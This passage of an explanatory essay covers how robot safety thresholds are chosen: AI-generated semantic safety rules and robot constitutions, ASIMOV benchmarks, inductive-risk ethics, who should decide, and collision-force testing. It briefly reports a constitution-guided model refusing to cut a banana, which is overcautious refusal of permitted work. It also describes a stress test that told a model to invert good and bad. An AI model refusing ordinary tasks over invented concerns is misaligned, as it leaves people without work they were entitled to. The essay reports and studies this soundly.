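Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample to build consensus. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a similar proposal to program cars with the combined answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey of trolley-style choices. However, averaging people's judgements doesn't create a consensus. If half the public wants cars to give cyclists 1.2 m and the other half wants 0.6 m, a car that leaves 0.9 m follows nobody's view. Cyclists are also a minority in most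 countries, so a majority could vote to give them less room. Counting the people in each car, as the German participants did, may also conflict with the ethics commission's ban on offsetting victims.

The answers can also depend on whose interests the question mentions. The questionnaire in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) gives three options when a cyclist is ahead: staying behind, overtaking within the lane, or overtaking in the opposite lane. Its description of the last option presents it as serving both the passenger, who wants to get to the office on time, and the cyclist, who wants a safe distance, but doesn't mention anyone who might be driving the other way.

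## When an AI model supplies the rule

Engineers can set most thresholds for a factory cell or a road before the machine starts work. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, the right clearance also depends on what the robot is carrying. Suppose a robot carrying a cup of hot tea 30 cm above a table at 0.5 m/s stops abruptly. Tea that slops over the rim keeps moving forward for the quarter of a second it takes to fall, so it lands about 12 cm ahead of the cup, or about 25 cm ahead at 1 m/s. An empty cup doesn't need this extra clearance and can pass over a laptop with little risk.

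A fixed clearance of 25 cm would be enough when the robot carries tea, but the robot would then take the same detour with an empty cup or a dry sponge. Writing a separate rule for every case takes too long, because 50 things to carry and 100 things to avoid make 5,000 pairs. Researchers have therefore started using AI models to supply the rules while the robot works.

### From a picture to a forbidden volume

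Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter of this kind for a robot arm. It works in five steps:

1. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene. Software separates the objects and turns each one into a cloud of points in space.
2. A vision model gives each object the closest label from a fixed list, such as "laptop".
3. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives a text that describes the scene and names the object in the gripper and one object nearby. It returns labels from a short menu. For a cup of water and a laptop, these are "above" (an unsafe position), "caution" (for movement nearby) and "constrained rotation" (for the gripper).
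4. Software fits a smooth shape around the laptop's points. Because the unsafe position is "above", it stretches the shape upwards beyond the arm's reach.
5. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of this shape, correcting the commands 45 times a second.

The language model never produces a distance. The distances come from the fitted shape and from how fast the gripper may approach it. If the shape is a simple ellipsoid, the score that the barrier function keeps above zero is:

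h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

- x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape.
- a, b and c are half the shape's length, width and height.

In one demonstration, the score, h, could fall by at most h² per second, or a quarter of that with "caution". A gripper approaching from the side could therefore move at up to 10 cm/s when it was 10 cm from a shape 40 cm wide, or 2.6 cm/s with caution. At the same distance from a shape 80 cm wide, the limits were 5 cm/s and 1.3 cm/s. The gripper has to approach large objects more slowly because the score measures distance relative to the object's size, which is unrelated to how dangerous a spill would be. The formula also has no separate term for splashing, so an engineer would have to enlarge the shape to allow for the tea.

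### How well the filter worked

Brunke and colleagues steered the arm by remote control through 40 movements with each of three set-ups: no filter, an ordinary collision filter, and their own filter. With a cup of water near some books, the arm was breaking at least one rule 70 per cent of the time without a filter and 65 per cent with the collision filter. With their filter, it broke none in any scene. This is good evidence that avoiding collisions doesn't stop a robot from carrying water over things the water could ruin.

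The researchers counted violations against the rules that the system had generated, so the perfect score doesn't show whether those rules missed any hazards. If GPT-4o had failed to flag the books, carrying water over them would not have counted as a violation.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the generated rules with a list of more than 50 correct ones. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99 per cent of the correct rules, but only 60 per cent of the rules it produced were correct. When they asked for all the rules at once, those figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. The researchers also revised the prompt until it was accurate enough on this data, so the model might do worse with unfamiliar objects.

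Unnecessary rules can slow a robot or leave it without a path. In a small user study, though, people moving bottles by remote control completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Nothing in the test scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the results don't show how the filter would perform if a patient reached for the cup.

### Who chose the centimetres

Other systems divide the work similarly. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, identifies objects that may get in the robot's way, and the system uses depth data to turn them into regions to avoid. The test instructions in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", name the objects but give no distance. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026)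 requires a minimum clearance, written d_safe, from every obstacle, and somebody has to set its value before the robot can move.

In Brunke and colleagues' system, four sources contribute to the threshold:

| Source | What it settles | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | Whether water above a laptop counts as unsafe | Test the model on many pairs of objects |
| The prompt writer | The menu of labels and the worked examples | Read the prompt |
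| The engineer | The shape, the approach speed and the tolerated tilt | Read the settings and measure the robot |
| The user | The description of the scene, unless a model writes it | Compare it with the room |

The engineer sets the clearance in centimetres, and the model determines whether it applies. Someone who thinks the clearance is too small should ask the engineer first, but the prompt writer may have caused the problem. The model can choose only "caution" or "no caution", so scalding tea and lukewarm water can't get different speed limits. Brunke and colleagues say that finer grades are possible, and each would need its own number.

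The list of object labels matters too. If an infusion pump isn't on the list, the vision model may label it "box". The language model then assesses the risk of carrying water over a box, and its answer may be reasonable for a box but endanger the patient.

### Two distances in a warehouse

In *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026), a language model plans a warehouse robot's next action by writing out its reasoning, and four layers of checks examine the plan. One layer requires the robot to stay more than 1.5 m from an active worker and 0.8 m from a stationary one. A person writes these rules by hand, so the language model doesn't choose the distances. But labelling a worker "stationary" cuts the required distance almost in half, and Temel doesn't explain how the software makes that distinction.

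Temel presents the two distances as an example of how to write a rule and gives no measurement, calculation or source for them. The paper cites ISO 10218 to support an independent safety layer, but that citation doesn't explain the distances.

The separation formula shows what the figures would allow for the robot in the earlier examples.

| Distance | What the worker does | Highest safe robot speed |
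|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.8 m | Stays still | 1.03 m/s |
| 0.8 m | Starts walking towards it at 1.6 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

For this robot, 0.8 m is enough at ordinary speeds only if a stationary worker stays still. A worker who has stopped to read a label may step back at any moment.

All four layers of checks finish within 462 ms in 95 per cent of cases, but a worker can walk 0.74 m in that time. Routine actions go through only two layers, which takes 57 ms.

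In 1,000 simulated hours, the checks reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 18.3 to 2.4 per cent. Without the layer that contains the distance rule, the share was 9.2 per cent. These results show that the software catches plans that break its rules. They would probably be similar if Temel had written 1.0 m instead of 1.5 m, so they don't justify either number.

### Robot constitutions

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using a model to write the rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model receives with every request.

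The researchers started with video frames of everyday tasks in homes and offices, recorded by robots and people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it. Gemini then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

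Thousands of such rules overlap, so software combined them into shorter lists, leaving out duplicates and conflicts. A language model then looked for a situation in which each rule would fail and amended the rule to cover it. For example, a ban on injuring people would prevent a robot surgeon from performing surgery, so the amended ban allows for minimising harm.

Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 injury records from US emergency departments to write test questions. The robot constitutions they tested came entirely from the altered pictures. Human raters voted on whether an instruction was undesirable, and their votes became the test's answer key. The researchers say that people should review and edit a constitution before using it, and that theirs are for research only.

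The best constitution matched the human votes 84.3 per cent of the time, averaged over two conditions. In the normal condition, the model scored 87.7 per cent with the constitution and 83.6 per cent without one. In the other, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution it had. It then scored 80.9 per cent with the constitution and 33.6 per cent without one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model without a constitution, which had to answer a vaguer question, but the constitution clearly helped most when the model's judgement was corrupted. The constitution was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, which makes it hard to review.

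The published rules contain very few numerical thresholds. For example, one rule is "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans." One integrator could take this to mean 0.25 m/s within 2 m of a person and another 1 m/s within 0.5 m, and both could claim to follow the constitution. Even words that seem clear can cause trouble. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

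### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Those test questions made up the first ASIMOV benchmark, named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories introduced the Three Laws of Robotics. It measured whether models agree with people about what a robot should do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* and used it to test leading models from September 2025.

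| Part | Size | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and predict how an action changes the risk | Three leading models averaged 92% on the injury; the top score on the action was 74% |
| Video | 287 clips | Spot a danger and the last moment to prevent it | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 s on average |
| Constraints | 164 images | Point only to objects that the robot's stated limits allow | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

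Five people labelled each written scenario and each clip, and the researchers discarded items if the raters disagreed too much. In the third part, a typical instruction was that the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with two. A model broke the limit if it pointed inside an object that the robot shouldn't handle. Because there were only 164 images, the true rate for the best model could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 46 per cent.

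The models already had the numbers in this part, but they failed because they also had to judge from a picture how much an object weighed or whether a gripper could hold it. If a robot has a 10 kg limit for lifting with one arm and misjudges a 25 kg box as 8 kg, it will try to lift the box with one arm, however carefully somebody chose the limit.

Training a robot model on 200 examples with written reasoning lowered its violation rate to the lowest of all. But the training and test images came from the same process, so the improvement may not carry over to a real kitchen.

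The figures are now a year old. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's July 2026 model made "significant gains" in following safety instructions and detecting people, and did better than other leading models. They also say that it stops a humanoid when a person is "nearby" and resumes work when the area is clear, but they don't give a distance. These results come from Google's own tests. At the same time, Google DeepMind (2026) released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct other robot software, including whether they enforce safety limits and ask people for clarification.

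Google is more cautious about relying on these abilities. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature that stops the robot when people come close "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A hospital that uses the model on a ward therefore needs some other system to keep the robot away from patients.

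### Whether collision safety is solved

Some people in AI safety argue that engineers have already solved collisions and excessive force, with methods that work whatever model controls the robot. They say almost nothing guards against the model choosing an action that is dangerous in context, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

Much of this is right. A separate safety layer can brake regardless of which model proposed the movement. Brunke and colleagues' collision filter did little to keep water away from books, and the models that Jindal and colleagues tested often failed to follow limits they had just been given. "Almost nothing" is a little strong because semantic filters and constitutions exist, though they are still research projects.

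The problem is solved only for enforcing a given number on a machine that stops predictably, unlike the humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested. Enforcement also depends on the model when the model's output selects the number. If a vision model wrongly labels a walking worker "stationary", a safety layer that works perfectly will enforce a distance of 0.8 m instead of 1.5 m.

The argument also leaves out how people chose the numbers. Better brakes don't change how many people would be hurt by contact at the permitted limit, and there would still be no limit for children. Decisions made in context have the same problem, because the robot can't act on "caution" until somebody turns it into a speed.

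### When identical scenes get different rules

An integrator who sets a distance of 0.8 m writes it in the risk assessment before the robot starts work. If a model selects the rule at run time, the same cup, table and patient may get different rules in the morning and the afternoon. Language models often pick their words partly at random, and a slightly different camera angle can change an object's label. The supplier may also have updated the model in between.

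Brunke and colleagues reduce this variation by querying the model about each position several times and taking the majority answer. They don't report how often the answers differed. Suppose each answer is independent and has a 90 per cent chance of being "unsafe". With five votes, two identical scenes would get different rules about 2 per cent of the time. If the chance were only 60 per cent, the rules would differ about 43 per cent of the time. Voting therefore helps least in borderline cases, where people are also most likely to dispute the result.

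Temel samples five lines of reasoning and treats disagreement among them as a warning. According to the paper's text, the robot acts normally if more than 80 per cent lead to the same action, slows down and keeps larger margins if 50 to 80 per cent do, and asks a person if fewer do. Four out of five is exactly 80 per cent, so the text calls for caution, but the paper's algorithm lets the robot act normally. Two firms could therefore follow the paper and build robots that behave differently when four of the five lines agree.

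It is harder to hold anyone to account when an AI model supplies the rule. The firm that signs the EU declaration for the machine would be responsible for rules it has never seen. The checksum on a UR3 shows when a safety setting has changed, but it wouldn't show that a supplier had updated a language model elsewhere. After an injury, investigators would need a record of the rule in force at that moment, because running the model again might produce a different one.

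Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that each permission cover one robot, one type of task and one site, with a named person responsible. The proposal comes from a company, and nobody has yet reviewed it independently. It would make clear who is accountable for a spill on a particular ward, but that person would still need a way to limit what the model can choose.

People could approve the possible values in advance. The ordinary separation distance from people would always apply, whatever the model's output. For a cup, the robot would start with a clearance of 25 cm from anything that liquid could damage, and drop it only if the model identified the cup as empty in all five answers. Two identical scenes could still get different clearances, but somebody would have approved both and could explain them.

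Unanimous answers can still be wrong. If the model mistook a full cup for an empty one in 10 per cent of its answers, and the errors were independent, all five would be wrong only one time in 100,000. But all five may depend on the same picture, and if glare hides the tea, they will probably all be wrong. Weighing the cup in the gripper would be a better check.

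## Choosing who should decide

Calling a distance safe means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. Measurements alone aren't enough to decide this, because the answer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. People who could get hurt may judge that differently from people who could lose output, so it matters who has the authority to choose.

### Why "safe" involves a value judgement

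Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk forces scientists to make ethical judgements. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

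The same reasoning applies to the claim that 0.8 m is far enough from the UR3. An integrator could rely on that distance when it is too short, or reject it when it is long enough. To keep the expected loss as low as possible, the integrator should rely on it only if:

p < R/(R + W)

- p is the chance that the distance is too short.
- W is the loss from relying on it if it is too short.
- R is the loss from rejecting it if it is long enough.

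Suppose the evidence leaves a 1 per cent chance that 0.8 m is too short. If W is 20 times R in a workshop, the integrator can tolerate a chance of up to 4.8 per cent and may use the distance. If W is 500 times R in a school, the limit is 0.2 per cent, and the same evidence isn't good enough. Laboratory tests can't measure these ratios, so somebody has to judge how much worse an injured child is than a slow robot.

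Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that such judgements also affect the earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting doubtful growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer than counting them as cancer. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

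The results were also ambiguous. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant increase in tumours, which could mean that the dose was harmless or that 50 rats were too few to reveal a 1 per cent increase. Countries that assumed dioxin has a harmless dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the US.

Robot researchers make similar choices. The Fraunhofer team set a strict test for including sex in its contact limits. The test makes robots less likely to run slowly because of a difference that isn't real, but it also makes the researchers more likely to miss a real difference, which would harm women.

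### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each make the right decision. In the UR3 example, the workshop and the school could likewise reach different decisions from the same 1 per cent figure.

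Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was serious. He also acknowledged that physics textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

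Jeffrey's view is hard to apply to a safety standard, because a controller needs a single number at which to stop the arm. To follow his advice, ISO would have to replace its walking speed of 1.6 m/s with a table of how many people exceed each speed, and leave the choice to each site. In practice, the integrator would usually choose, and its customer is paying for a fast robot. A manufacturer that ships thousands of home robots with the same setting would be choosing for every household. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* similarly concludes that scientific advisers can't avoid such judgements, because of the form in which they have to report.

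Jeffrey's argument still supports two improvements. A committee can publish the measured distribution beside its chosen number, so that readers can see how many people it doesn't cover. It can also publish separate numbers for places where mistakes have different consequences, such as workshops and school corridors. Someone still has to choose these numbers, but it doesn't have to be the people who took the measurements.

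### When an imposed risk is acceptable

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) compares three ways of deciding how safe is safe enough: professional judgement, comparison with risks that society already tolerates, and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. It concludes that none is sufficient alone and argues that people accept options rather than risks. A worker may accept a small chance of a broken hand if the alternative is a more dangerous machine, but not if the employer could halve that chance by moving a walkway.

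Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed that a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

Suppose a smaller stop zone earns a factory €20,000 a year and adds €50 a year in expected injury costs for each of ten workers. The benefit far exceeds the total cost, but the change fails Fischhoff's test if the workers get nothing. To pass, the factory could pay them or remove another hazard that matters more to them. A courier who walks past every day gets neither, so the factory would also have to reroute the courier or keep the larger zone.

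Fischhoff also objects to using the same maximum risk for everyone. One person may choose to live beside a chemical plant for the cheap housing and short commute, while a child may live there because the parents couldn't afford to move when the plant opened. If both face a one-in-a-million risk, a fixed limit treats them alike, even though only the first person chose the risk and benefits from it.

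Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can outweigh it. Without such exceptions, nobody could drive. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian but accept a chance of 1 in a billion. Hansson allows the exposure only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to drive. Someone who walks past a delivery robot gets no comparable benefit unless the robots replace more dangerous vans.

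The two theories can show that the courier has a complaint, but neither gives a basis for choosing between 0.8 m and 0.9 m. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have produced only sketches.

### Four possible authorities

Technical experts understand how the numbers depend on each other. A group that votes on a walking speed without knowing the robot's reaction time can't tell how much protection it is choosing. The main objection to letting experts decide is that they can know how to measure harm without knowing how much of it other people should tolerate. Fischhoff adds that professionals have too little contact with the public to know which trade-offs people would accept. Strawn and Sokol (2023) similarly warn in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that a system may not be safe for everyone if developers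 alone choose its goals.

Experts can calculate the number after somebody else has chosen the goal. This can work if the goal is precise, such as "cover 99 per cent of the people who use this corridor". The public must still allow for expert error. Hansson notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

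The people who bear the risk could decide for themselves, by consent or bargaining. In medicine, the best argument for this is that patients usually know their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. A worker may also know things an engineer doesn't, such as how often people squeeze past a robot's arm. The same article gives the objection that patients can be biased or poorly informed.

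Consent is also harder to apply to technology. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that a doctor typically deals with one patient, while a technology affects many people. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that nobody can identify everyone affected, and that giving each of them a veto would be unrealistic. Asking for consent also limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished plan. Elected representatives can join the discussion while the plan can still change, but individuals then lose their veto.

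A legislature or regulator can act for people who can't bargain, including children and people who haven't yet encountered the robot. It can also force a firm to comply, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. However, a majority may shift risk onto a minority, a problem that a legal limit on the risk to any one person reduces. Few politicians will study stopping distances, but the legislature can set the goal and let experts work out the number, under instructions the public can read.

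The firm knows its machine best and can correct a bad setting within days. If it has to pay for injuries as well as lost output, it has a reason to balance the two. But a firm can lose only what it owns. Suppose a firm worth €2 million runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing €10 million of harm. The expected harm is €10,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is €2,000, so it would save money by refusing a €5,000-a-year precaution that removes the risk. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer charges more for dangerous settings.

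Victims must also be able to show who is responsible. Perlo and colleagues ask who should pay if a highly autonomous robot surgeon removes a healthy organ. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

Serious accidents can ruin a business, though bruises from a robot arm attract much less attention. The self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after the accident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. The regulator acted long before any court could have, so the case is weak evidence that liability is enough.

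It is probably best to divide the decision. A public authority would decide what share of people to protect and how much risk any one person may face, after hearing from the people at risk. Experts would turn these choices into a number, and a workplace could agree on a stricter one. Liability would cover unanticipated harms.

### Whose consent counts

People near a robot differ in what they gain from it and in how freely they can refuse the risk.

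| Person | Benefit | Ability to consent | What can support or replace consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained worker | Pay, and perhaps less heavy work | Can agree, but refusing may cost the job | Collective agreement and a right to stop the robot |
| Resident who bought the robot | Its services | Can agree, but only for themselves | Clear information and limits that the owner can't loosen |
| Visitor | Usually little | Can agree if warned before coming near | A cautious default and an easy way to switch the robot off |
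| Child | Depends on the robot and household | Can't give full consent | A parent's permission, within a legal limit |
| Passer-by | Usually none | Nobody can realistically ask | A public rule and compensation for injury |

Pay benefits workers but doesn't prove that they consented freely. Someone who might lose a work visa may feel unable to refuse a dangerous machine that someone with other job options could refuse. A collective agreement is better evidence of consent because workers can object as a group, but it doesn't cover a cleaner who works for another company.

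A resident who buys a robot might accept a few bruises for a faster one, but guests never agreed to that. The manufacturer could let owners make the contact limit stricter but not looser. This restricts the owner's freedom, which is reasonable if other people visit the home.

Parents routinely accept risks for their children, such as cycling to school, but they can't give informed permission for robot contact because there are no measured contact limits for children. A parent who ticks a box to accept "low-force contact" can't know what force would injure a four-year-old. Until those limits are measured, a parent's permission shouldn't replace a rule that keeps the robot from touching the child, except where touch is the purpose of the robot.

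Robots often can't tell these groups apart. If a child or a passer-by could plausibly come within reach, it is safest to set the threshold for them. Jeffrey's objection to the strictest standard applies here too, because the rule will be too cautious when only trained workers are present. A locked door or separate working hours can allow a faster setting without exposing anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

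### Is there a correct threshold?

Who should decide is partly a question in metaethics, which asks whether moral claims can be true and what would make them so. On one view, there is a correct answer to how much risk people may impose on each other, and a good procedure helps find it. On another, no such answer exists in advance, and a threshold is acceptable because a fair procedure produced it.

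John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A criminal trial has a correct result that doesn't depend on the procedure, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. In a series of fair bets, no division of the money is correct in advance, so whatever the players end up with is fair. The dispute is whether setting a threshold is more like the trial or the bets.

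The strongest reason to believe these questions have correct answers is that a fair procedure can produce a terrible rule. If a well-run panel allowed robots to break children's fingers, most people would think the panel had made a mistake, not that its vote had made the injuries acceptable. The best argument for the procedural view is that it is hard to believe a walking speed of 1.6 m/s is morally better than 1.65 m/s, yet the standard must include one of them. Both arguments are convincing, and they are compatible because some thresholds are wrong whoever approves them, and a fair procedure can choose among the rest. People will disagree about which thresholds are wrong, particularly when a lower limit would protect a few people but heavily burden everyone else.

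The grounds for objecting to a decision differ between the two views. If there is a correct answer, objectors should look for better evidence or moral arguments, and it doesn't matter much who sat on the committee. On the procedural view, excluding everyone who works nights would be reason enough to reopen the decision, even if the number looked reasonable.

The views also treat disagreement between countries differently. Someone who believes in correct answers would first check whether the countries disagree about facts. Dioxin either has a harmless dose or it doesn't, so countries that gave different answers can't all be right. If the countries agree on the facts but accept different levels of risk under similar conditions, this person would conclude that at least one has made a moral mistake. On the procedural view, both may have acceptable rules if each gave the people affected a fair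 say. A cultural relativist would say that each rule is right if it fits that society's values, even if nobody held a vote.

Relativism doesn't easily justify a rule to minorities, because cyclists in a country of drivers may not share the values that supposedly justify it. Under the procedural view, a committee's fair vote doesn't explain why people should accept the number in a standard their country had no part in writing. Believing that there are correct answers avoids both problems, but it can encourage powerful countries to treat their own habits as moral facts. Krügel and Uhl found similar preferences in eight countries, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the similarity could reflect either a shared moral truth or a shared way of reacting to the survey.

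### Procedures that have changed a rule

Even people who believe that correct thresholds exist have a practical reason to consult those affected. The US National Academies warned in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that people who reject the assumptions behind a risk assessment may see its results as illegitimate, even if the analysis is good. Consultation can also uncover facts that experts missed. There is little published evidence that it has changed a threshold for robots, so the clearest cases come from related fields.

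In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a stronger role than the consultation that EU law requires. Where safety law leaves an employer several ways to prevent accidents, the council shares the decision. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A council could use this power to argue for a larger stop zone or a different walkway, but it can't approve a distance below the legal minimum. It also doesn't represent visitors.

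ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped to change a standard for household appliances. The international version, IEC 60335-1, largely left out use by young children and people with reduced abilities. ANEC campaigned to include them, and the European version now covers children aged eight and over and people with reduced abilities, provided that someone supervises or instructs them. Testers also check openings with a probe the size of a child's finger. This is a useful precedent for home robots because protecting a wider group of people led to a different measurement.

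Parents helped create a geometric rule for cars in the United States. In 2002, Greg Gulbransen reversed over his two-year-old son Cameron, who died. He and other parents campaigned for a law, and Congress passed one in 2008. Under the rule that followed, drivers must be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the car, which in practice requires a camera. The regulator expected cameras to prevent 58 to 69 deaths a year once every vehicle had one.

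In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief complained that driverless taxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. A California law passed in 2024 lets emergency officials set keep-out zones, which operators must direct their fleets to leave or avoid within two minutes. The requirement took effect in July 2026. Firefighters had detailed records and direct access to politicians, which most passers-by lack.

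Organisers of citizens' panels use random selection to reach people who wouldn't normally take part. They choose a group that resembles the population, pay its members for their time and let them question experts. In 2020, a French panel of 150 people on climate policy proposed cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, but President Emmanuel Macron declined to adopt the proposal. A panel can produce a clear number, but it has little power unless the authority promises in advance to adopt that number or explain publicly why not.

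Public pressure can also weaken a safety rule. Wales cut its default speed limit on built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph in September 2023. Nearly half a million people signed a petition against the change, and in 2024 the Welsh government revised its guidance to make exceptions easier. Some councils have since returned selected roads to 30 mph. Yet casualties on roads with 20 and 30 mph limits fell by about a quarter in the first year. The petition showed that many people valued the lost time, but left open what pedestrians would have agreed to. A consultation on a robot's speed should therefore record who responds, because the people who save time may greatly outnumber those at risk.

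Participation takes time, and delay can lead to deaths. The US rear-visibility rule was due in 2011, but the regulator issued it only in 2014, after parents and consumer groups had sued, and it didn't apply to all new cars until 2018. Much of that delay came from disputes over cost, not from the parents. Delay can also keep a safer machine out of use. An authority can limit the harm by adopting a cautious provisional number while it consults.

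A firm with money and expertise can dominate a consultation as easily as it can dominate a committee, for example by submitting hundreds of pages that nobody else has time to check. Other participants can have conflicts of interest. A works council may accept a faster robot to save jobs, and whoever runs a citizens' panel chooses the experts it hears. Paying for independent technical advice helps participants with fewer resources, and publishing each participant's interests lets outsiders spot conflicts. If industry benefits from a provisional number, it has a reason to prolong the consultation, so the number should become stricter on a fixed date unless the authority publishes reasons to keep it.

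## Checking that a machine keeps its rules

After someone chooses a threshold, a tester must check whether the machine keeps to it. The tester writes down exactly what the machine should do, lists the conditions it will work in, measures it under those conditions, allows for error, and repeats the measurements when something changes.

### Writing a claim that a test can fail

Yang and colleagues point out that "The robot shall yield to pedestrians" isn't testable until somebody restates it as a measurable distance. A testable version might read: "In automatic mode, carrying up to 5 kg, the arm comes to rest at least 0.25 m from a person who approaches at up to 1.6 m/s." This tells the tester what to vary, including the load, the direction of approach and the part of the arm that leads. For industrial robots, Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a table, Annex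 G, for checking compliance with each design and safety requirement.

A claim that leaves out one of the machine's modes can hide a failure. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a waist-high robot that collects litter in parks. In autonomous mode its target speed was 0.3 m/s. Under remote control it went faster and its impact force exceeded the acceptable limit, so a claim about autonomous mode alone wouldn't have covered someone standing nearby while a person steered the robot.

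The conditions also include the people and objects the robot will meet. Most standard test pieces represent adults at work, so the panel of experts made its own. These represented a standing five-year-old (1 m tall), a squatting one (50 cm), a hiking pole 2 cm thick and the chrome leg of a charcoal grill, 1.1 cm thick. The panel covered all but the grill leg in dark cloth or denim, because clothing affects how well a sensor detects a person. The robot's camera detected the objects in most cases, but it missed the grill leg in at least one test, and a robot that knocks over a grill can scatter embers onto people nearby.

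The camera wasn't safety-rated, so the robot's certified protection was its bumper, which works only after it touches something. That made it important to measure the force of the contact.

### Measuring a collision

A contact-force device imitates a part of the body. IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, describes one with springs and plastic plates that give way as far as the body part would. A sensor measures the total force, and a separate layer records how the pressure spreads over the contact surface. The tester places the device where a person might be and lets the robot hit it or press against it.

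The spring used in the test has to match the stiffness of the body part. In the spring model behind the contact limits, the force of an impact rises with the square root of the stiffness. Testing a blow to the chest (25 N/mm) with the spring for a hand (75 N/mm) would therefore give a reading about 70 per cent too high.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes a commercial device that measures forces from 20 to 500 N, a thousand times a second, with a certified error of up to 3 N. That error is about 1 per cent of a 280 N limit but 6 per cent of a 50 N limit. Recording starts only when the force reaches 20 N, so the device couldn't check the 19 N limit that would spare nine women in ten from pain at the breastbone. Recording then continues for five seconds, long enough to capture the first blow and any pressing that follows.

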